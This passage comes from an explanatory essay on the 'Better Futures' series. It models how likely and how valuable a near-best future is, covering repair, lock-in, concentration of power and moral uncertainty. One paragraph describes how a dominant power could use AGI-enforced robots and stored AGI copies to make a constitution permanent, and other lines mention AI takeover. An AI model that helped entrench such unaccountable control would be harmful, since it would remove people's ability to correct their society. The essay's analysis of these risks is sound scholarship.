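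A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, for example, though these may be among the best things money can buy on a view that values only pleasure. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* adds that moral trade matters only if some but not all people have correct views and those people have significant power, which may be unlikely. The objection is fair, but the coin collector's example suggests that a small minority could do well if others need few resources to supply what it wants.

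### If nobody aims at the good

People sometimes reach a target they don't care about. A sailor may have no interest in the island their ship is heading for but still help it get there, because their pay depends on doing their job. Most people in history have wanted wealth for themselves and their families rather than for the world, yet by trading and cooperating they made the world far richer.

Forethought doubts that this could produce a mostly-great future, because people's private aims would have to match overall value very closely. Someone who loves owning books will end up with far more than someone who just wants to be well read. Similarly, people who want knowledge only because it is useful will produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake. Self-interested people might also create digital servants with bad lives, and they would have little reason to create wonderful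 experiences that only a very different kind of mind could have.

On one theory, having a good experience tends to make people believe that it is good. If that were true and welfare were all that mattered, self-interested people might all end up seeking the same valuable experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this theory has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it.

Minimum thresholds are much more likely to be met as a by-product of self-interest, at least where the people affected can do something about a failure. A city can get electricity and clean water without altruism because residents want these things and will pay or vote for them. But digital minds designed never to complain can't press for better treatment, and people who will never exist can't object to a decision not to create them. So it is a mistake to give every dimension the same probability p, since some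 thresholds may be easy to meet without any altruism, while others may depend on it almost entirely.

### How MacAskill's estimate changed

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill first estimated the future's expected value at under 1% of the best future's. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise the estimate to about 10%, and he lowered it to 5–10% after closer analysis. Forethought presents that range as his best guess. He calls it a big caveat that the range leaves out s-risks, which are futures with suffering on an astronomical scale.

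MacAskill changed his view of how well people might steer towards the target, but the target itself didn't become any wider. In a product model with ten independent factors, an expected value of 1% requires an average score of 0.63 on each factor, while 5–10% requires 0.74–0.79. A moderate improvement on each factor can therefore make the future five to ten times as valuable. But if threats are as dangerous as Moorhouse and MacAskill fear, the omission of s-risks could matter more than the whole revision.

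### When a society can repair its failures

A society can also fail at first and succeed later. Suppose it returns to each failed dimension k times and has a chance r of fixing it each time. A dimension is still failing at the end only if it failed at the start, which has probability 1 − p, and every attempt to repair it failed too, which has probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The pass probability is therefore

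1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)ᵏ.

With 20 independent dimensions and a 50% chance of clearing the threshold on each, the chance of clearing all of them without repair is about one in a million. If each round of repair has a 20% chance of fixing each remaining failure, 20 rounds cut the chance of failure on each dimension from 50% to about 0.6% and raise the chance of clearing every threshold to 89%.

| Rounds of repair (k) | Chance that a dimension is still failing | Joint probability P for 20 dimensions |
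|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | 16% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 33% |
| 15 | 1.8% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 89% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 99% |

Repair also makes the number of dimensions much less important. Twelve rounds give about an even chance of clearing all 20 thresholds, and each doubling of the number of dimensions requires about three more rounds to keep the same chance. With 40 rounds, P would be 88% even for 2,000 dimensions. If repair works this well, it hardly matters whether freedom is counted as two dimensions or ten.

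However, the result depends heavily on r, and nobody knows what r is. If each round has a 10% chance of fixing a failure instead of 20%, P after 20 rounds is 29%. If the chance is 5%, P is 1.9%. The number of rounds is equally uncertain, because a round could be an election, a generation or the rise and fall of a civilisation.

Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, notes that in 2018 MacAskill imagined billions of people debating moral questions for perhaps 10,000 years before humanity settled its future. Torges's impression is that thinkers in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, because AI could do so much of the thinking. Torges agrees that AI can help people learn facts much faster but argues that their values still change at a human pace. If each round of repair requires a new generation, 20 rounds would take about 500 years.

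A society can therefore fail on many dimensions today and still have good prospects. Forethought uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future but hasn't reached it. In the repair model, such a society has a high r and plenty of time.

Repair works better for reaching modest thresholds than near-best ones. A society can often tell that people are hungry or unfree and improve matters step by step, but small improvements may not lead to the best possible future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter cites Gerald Gaus's point in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the best improvement nearby can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. A society that makes only small improvements may reach a point where no further small change helps, even though a better future is possible.

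### Relapse and failures nobody notices

The formula assumes a success is permanent. But each round could undo some earlier progress, as when a country that became democratic turns autocratic again. Suppose each failed dimension still has a chance r = 20% of repair per round, but each successful one has a chance s of failing again. After many rounds, the pass probability settles at r/(r + s), where the number of new repairs matches the number of new failures.

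If s is 5%, the pass probability on each dimension settles at 80%, and the chance of passing on all 20 at once is 1.2%. If s is 1%, that chance is 38%. Further rounds don't help, because new failures keep appearing, and P again falls geometrically as the number of dimensions grows. For an even chance of passing on all 20 at once, repair has to be about 28 times as likely as relapse.

A society also has to notice a failure before it can fix it. A thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations of a padlock with four wheels of ten digits, but needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit. Similarly, people who can see which part of their society is going wrong can correct one dimension at a time.

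For many past injustices, the victims provided this signal. According to Forethought, much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others, which chickens can't do. If one failure in ten is never noticed, then with p = 0.5, at least 5% of dimensions will still be failing however long repair goes on, and P can never exceed 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### How lock-in ends repair

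Some events could permanently prevent repair. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses *lock-in*, a point after which far fewer outcomes are likely. A locked-in society can still change, but only within a narrow range.

Rulers have failed to control the distant future because they die, they can't choose their successors' values, and rivals or new inventions disrupt their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, might remove all these limits. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use it to make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, make every military and police robot obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. If the AGI's goals seemed to drift, a stored copy of the original could check them, as if Americans could bring back James Madison to interpret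 the US Constitution.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Values might also be locked in if rulers lived indefinitely, or if a society designed its children and digital minds to share its current beliefs. If distant star systems were easy to defend, the groups that first settled them might hold them forever.

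A government could make its control permanent in stages. It might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Repair could therefore become impossible long before anyone has the technology to block it permanently.

If lock-in comes before the first round of repair, k is 0 and the pass probability is just p. The joint probability for 20 independent dimensions is then pⁿ again, or about one in a million when p is 0.5. Repairs would have raised it to 89%, but only if society had been free to make them.

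Even a modest recurring risk of lock-in greatly lowers P. Suppose there is a 10% chance before every round that lock-in ends all repair. The society then gets nine rounds on average, and P is about 28%. In 47% of cases it gets five rounds or fewer, and its chance of an acceptable future is less than 3%.

These figures treat the dimensions as independent, which is hard to believe if a single dictator or AI system decides them all. Whether P is as low as pⁿ then depends on who is in control and what they value.

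Lock-in might be less final than it sounds. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* points out that a power that dominated Earth would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years. Lock-in may therefore end eventually, but that would do little for anyone who suffers before then. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* suggests that immortal people might learn from their mistakes better than mortal ones. If so, immortal rulers could keep correcting their mistakes, provided they wanted to. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly in ways other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

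Lock-in can also prevent relapse, as a lasting ban on slavery would, but it can preserve a failure too, such as a law that treats digital minds as property. People who adopt a permanent law may not know which they are doing. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill therefore suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, especially on questions such as AI rights and the use of space. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and replaced them nine years later.

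### When attention and resources are limited

The repair model assumes that a society can work on all its failures at once without working less effectively on any of them. If attention or money is scarce, each new dimension leaves less for the others and lowers their odds.

Suppose a society has 100 units of attention, which it divides equally among its dimensions. A dimension is certain to fail with no attention, and every ten units it gets halve its chance of failure. If there are five dimensions, each gets 20 units, so each has a 25% chance of failure and a 75% chance of passing. The table compares this society with one where each dimension has a 75% chance of passing however many dimensions there are.

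| Number of dimensions | Pass probability with shared attention | P with shared attention | P if the pass probability stays at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 29% | 1 in 46 billion | 0.3% |

When the society divides its attention among its problems, P falls faster than geometrically as the number of problems grows. The society does better than its rival with two problems but far worse with twenty.

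Limited attention also makes repair less effective. In the earlier example, about ten of the 20 dimensions fail at the start. If the society can work on only one failure per round, with the same 20% chance of success, fixing ten failures takes 50 rounds on average. After 20 rounds, the chance that it has fixed everything is 2.9%, compared with 89% if it can work on every failure at once.

Attention may be more or less scarce depending on how fast the world changes. MacAskill expects advanced AI to drive explosive technological progress, so questions about digital minds, space and the distribution of power could all arise within a few years or decades. The same AI could do an enormous amount of thinking. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated versions of their own moral reflection. That would help most where the right answer is hard to find, and much less where people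 already have the answer but legislators still have to agree on a law, or where, as Torges argues, people need time to change what they care about.

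## What the argument implies about where effort pays

If the value of the future is close to zero because it depends on many factors, it could be much higher. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, doubts that anyone could raise it much. In a comment on the *Better Futures* series, he argued that if value is a product of many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any intervention, and the result will still be an extreme failure.

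Shulman thinks effort, such as work to prevent a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims, is worth far more in a world that isn't fragile. In a fragile world, someone might multiply the future's value by ten, but only from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible to 10⁻⁹. In the other kind, wealth, better reasoning and easier bargaining systematically lead people to get things right, so a society that avoids disaster ends up close to the best.

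This advice can hold even if a reader thinks the fragile world is much more likely. Suppose the reader gives the fragile world a probability of 99% and the other world 1%. Multiplying the value of the fragile world by ten adds about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the expected value. Cutting the chance of disaster in the other world by one in ten million adds 10⁻⁹, which is slightly more.

### What it is worth to secure one dimension

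The same problem arises with thresholds. Suppose each dimension has an independent 50% chance of passing, and someone raises one dimension's chance to 100%. This doubles P, the probability that every dimension passes, however many dimensions there are, but the absolute gain halves with each added dimension.

| Number of dimensions | P before | P after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
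| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | Practically none |

MacAskill replied to Shulman that the objection works if there are 100 factors but maybe not if there are five. He suggested that effort might have the most impact if value is a product of relatively few factors. He added that people could try to make the difference in worlds where society has got all but one factor right, or could improve all the factors together.

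Securing a dimension matters only in the all-but-one case, where the future would have failed on that dimension and passed on all the others. This case has probability pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p), which explains the figures in the table. For a given n, the probability is highest when p = 1 − 1/n, so that a future fails on one dimension on average. The gain peaks at 8.2 percentage points with five dimensions (p = 0.8) and at 0.37 points with 100 (p = 0.99). In both cases P is already about one in three without the work, so securing a single dimension raises P most when the conjunctive argument's pessimistic conclusion is false.

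Effort would do more good if people could wait to see which dimension is failing. With five dimensions that each have a 50% chance of success, exactly one fails in 15.6% of futures. Someone who could fix that dimension would add 15.6 points to P, five times as much as someone who had to choose a dimension in advance. This is a reason for saving some effort for later, although lock-in might come before anyone could use it.

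Improving everything at once helps more, but it doesn't fully answer Shulman. Raising all five pass probabilities from 50% to 60% increases P from 3.1% to 7.8%. With 100 dimensions, the same improvement multiplies P by about 80 million but still leaves it below 10⁻²². So anyone unsure how many dimensions there are should mostly plan for there being few, because their efforts will make little difference if there are many and the pass probabilities are middling.

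### Weak factors and broad improvements

In the product model, increasing one factor raises the total by the size of the increase times the product of the other factors. The philosopher Adam Elga has made the same calculation for two risks that humanity has to survive. Raising the chance of surviving the more dangerous risk does more good than raising the chance of surviving the other by the same amount. Similarly, if a society scores 0.2 on digital minds and 0.8 on peace, adding 0.1 to the first score raises the product by 0.08, while adding it to the second raises the product by only 0.02. The weakest factor is the best one to work on unless it is much harder to improve.

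In a note to *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought considers factors that all start with the same average score. Spreading a fixed total improvement evenly across them does more good than putting it all into one, but the difference can be very small. With five factors averaging 0.5 and a total improvement of 0.1, the expected product of the scores rises from 3.13% to 3.80% if the improvement is spread evenly and to 3.75% if it all goes to one factor. The stronger argument for broad actions is that they might not have to divide a fixed total improvement between factors. Better leaders, for instance, could improve decisions about prisons without making worse ones about space.

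### Making dimensions succeed together

The simplest case of MacAskill's proposal to make the factors more correlated has two dimensions, each with a 50% chance of passing.

| Result | Independent | Always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 25% | 50% |
| Only one passes | 50% | 0% |
| Neither passes | 25% | 50% |

Correlation doubles both the chance of an acceptable future and the chance of total failure. Suppose passing on both is worth 1 and passing on only one is worth nothing. If failing on both is also worth nothing, correlation doubles the expected value. If failing on both is worth −1, correlation leaves the expected value at zero. If it is worth −2, correlation lowers the expected value from −0.25 to −0.5. The strategy therefore raises the expected value only if total failure is less bad than total success is good. The *Better Futures* model can't show whether this is so because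 it leaves out futures worse than nothing.

The expected product of five independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/32. Forethought calculates that it rises to 1/6 if the scores are always identical. The chance of a mostly-great future rises proportionally more, from 0.08% to about 13%, but the chance of a future worth less than a thousandth of the best also rises, from 18% to 25%.

### Who would make the decisions

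Forethought connects this with empowering responsible actors, meaning people who are cooperative, humble, competent and morally serious, and who don't want power for themselves. AI researchers can help such people by choosing which companies to work for, though they will lose most of this influence once AI automates their research. Journalists can help by exposing bad behaviour, and voters and investors can help by choosing whom to support.

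MacAskill's idea of a single decision-maker could offer a better chance of getting everything right than many separate decision-makers, even if that person did somewhat worse on each factor. If independent decision-makers have a 50% chance of getting each of five factors right, they get all five right 3.1% of the time. A single decision-maker who got either everything right or everything wrong would only have to get everything right more often than that. If the independent decision-makers had a 90% chance on each factor, the single decision-maker would have to get everything right more than 59% of the time.

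That comparison assumes that one ruler's decisions would all succeed or fail together, but they needn't. A ruler could keep the peace, protect free speech and still be wrong about digital minds. If the ruler had an independent 50% chance of getting each dimension right, P would be 3.1%, as before. Centralising power may make the results somewhat correlated, because the same values and advisers would shape every decision, but nobody knows by how much.

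The ruler may also be worse than average. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many of the ways it comes about, such as coups, are illegitimate or favour the wrong people. A ruler with only a 20% chance of getting two dimensions right together would do worse than two independent decision-makers with a 50% chance on one dimension each, who would have a 25% chance of getting both right. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that unchecked rulers could make extremely harmful choices. MacAskill himself says that centralised power has a terrible record and that the argument needs much more investigation before anyone acts on it.

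*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is a guardedly optimistic essay about control of artificial superintelligence. It argues that people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances possible. But Forethought gives reasons to expect power to make people worse. They may give in to temptation, stop caring about their old ideals or surround themselves with people who never disagree with them. They may also have been wrong about their own motives from the start, since sincerely believing that you would use power well helps you get it. Perfect knowledge would help with these problems only if the ruler wanted to hear about them.

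Concentrated power also makes trade less useful. Suppose that 10% of people hold the correct moral view, and that with 10% of the world's resources they could use trade to reach a future worth 40% of the best. If one person chosen at random held all the power instead, there would be a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of one that might be worth very little. The expected value would be only a little over 10% of the best, even though the future's dimensions would be more closely correlated.

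Some ways of helping many dimensions at once don't require a single ruler. Forethought suggests AI tools for checking facts, making forecasts and advising governments, along with an agency that rates AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs. It also proposes protections against coups, such as training AI systems to follow the law and buying military AI from several suppliers. In his reply to Shulman, MacAskill said that making factors more correlated could mean preventing the kind of disaster Shulman described, in which a dictator takes over a society that would otherwise have done well. So the same argument can support either centralising power or preventing someone from seizing it, depending on what would happen otherwise.

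### Acting for the more hopeful worlds

The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* argues that someone who is almost certain that people will converge on the correct moral views should work on survival, while someone who is almost certain that they won't should try to make their own views prevail. Anyone in between, it argues, should encourage more reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill resist the second lesson. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they compare a world in which almost nobody's values converge with one in which many humans, aliens and AIs would come to accept the correct view and act on it. They think a middle case, where humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, is less plausible than people often assume. If near-best futures are a very narrow target, shared human preferences probably aren't specific enough to make everyone aim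 for the same future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then estimate what one person could achieve in each world. In the first, someone has a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. A lifetime of seeking power might increase their share a hundredfold, and so raise the value of the future to about one millionth. In the second world, the chance of survival is 80%, and the expected value given survival is 10% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add about one millionth of the best. They think a dedicated person could do better than that without seeking power.

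This resembles Shulman's reasoning and has the same weakness. The conclusion depends on a guess about how much one person can change, and a guess of one in 100,000 is very hard to check.

Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than it seems, because catastrophes may be most likely in worlds whose futures would have had little value anyway. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2% and the expected value given survival is 19% of the best future's value. If it is badly run, the figures are 38% and 1%. Someone who learns that they have prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed beforehand.

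Shulman advises protecting worlds that would otherwise go well, which avoids this problem only if people can tell which worlds those are. Forethought also mentions, on the other side, that if AI can get much more out of each unit of computing power than people expect, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a good future could also contain more value. It thinks the first argument is stronger but admits that this is debatable.

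### Comparing stakes between moral views

MacAskill accepts Shulman's argument only for worlds in which getting things right is easy because people converge on the correct view. Getting things right could also be easy because the correct moral view is undemanding. On some views, value has a low upper limit, so a happy civilisation on one planet might already be near-best. On others, every additional galaxy of happy people matters as much as the first, so a one-planet civilisation would achieve almost none of the possible value.

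Both kinds of view can rate the best future at 100% and extinction at 0, but MacAskill thinks it would be a big mistake to assume that the difference between 0 and 100% is therefore equally large on each view. He thinks this assumption seems natural only because of the notation.

Suppose a reader thinks the undemanding view and the demanding one are equally likely to be right. One project would raise the value of the future by 10 percentage points on the undemanding view, and another would raise it by one point on the demanding view. If a near-best future matters equally on both views, the first project is ten times as good. If it matters 1,000 times as much on the demanding view, the second project is 100 times as good. So the reader can't choose between the projects just by comparing percentages.

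*Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses a similar rule, which scores the worst possible outcome as 0 and the best as 1 on every view. It objects that it isn't clear why the worst outcome should affect the scale at all, and that the rule might open people up to extortion. Another option is to give each view's scores the same variance, which equalizes how much the scores typically vary rather than their range. No such rule has won general acceptance. MacAskill's position is reasonable, but if the stakes can differ without limit, a very demanding view could determine what someone should do even if they think it is almost certainly false.

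### Improving ordinary futures or aiming for the best

In the 2026 discussion with Moorhouse, Rafael Ruiz de Lira, a philosophy PhD student at the London School of Economics, questioned whether people should aim for near-best futures at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared reaching such a future to sailing to an island. Ruiz de Lira prefers to compare society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. On his view, the priority is to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better water.

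Ruiz de Lira agrees that near-best futures are a narrow target. But the series predicts that humanity will miss it, so he sees a choice between two approaches that will both probably fail. One of them at least brings reliable improvements along the way. He asks whether the case for the other depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

Moorhouse conceded that the island image is misleading in several ways. Life on board matters whether or not the ship arrives, the route may matter too, and possible futures may not divide neatly into success and failure. He also agreed that the strategy with the best chance of a great future could be a bad one overall, for instance if it meant centralising power and hoping that the ruler chose well. He thinks that trying to make great futures more likely is a useful rule of thumb for raising expected value, but that people shouldn't follow it at any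 cost. Even a plan that did maximise expected value might be wrong if it was a long shot that would probably end badly.

Moorhouse compared this rule of thumb to "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people should focus on reducing existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that maxipok assumes nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. A similar assumption would make improving ordinary futures pointless.

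In the simple model from the start, where a near-best future has a 10% chance, the value of raising that chance depends on how good the other futures are. If they are all 1% as good as the best, raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.0099 to the expected value. If they are 60% as good, it adds only 0.004. Improving the other futures by 1% of the best future's value adds 0.009 in either case. So when ordinary futures are already fairly good, improving them can add more than twice as much expected value as a similar increase in the chance of a near-best future, though the two may not be equally difficult.

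Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will recommend much the same actions, such as preventing the concentration of power. Ruiz de Lira replied with Gaus's point that improvements can lead away from the ideal, so the overlap may not be complete.

Moorhouse's point that a tiny fraction of the best future can still be wonderful also bears on Shulman's objection. If the best future contained 10³⁰ good lives and value were proportional to their number, a future worth 10⁻²⁰ of it would still contain ten billion good lives. On those assumptions, even the tenfold gain that Shulman treats as negligible would be worth far more than everything humanity has achieved. Shulman could reply that preventing a disaster in a less fragile world would be worth vastly more, but that would be a reason to prioritize preventing the disaster and wouldn't make the tenfold gain negligible.
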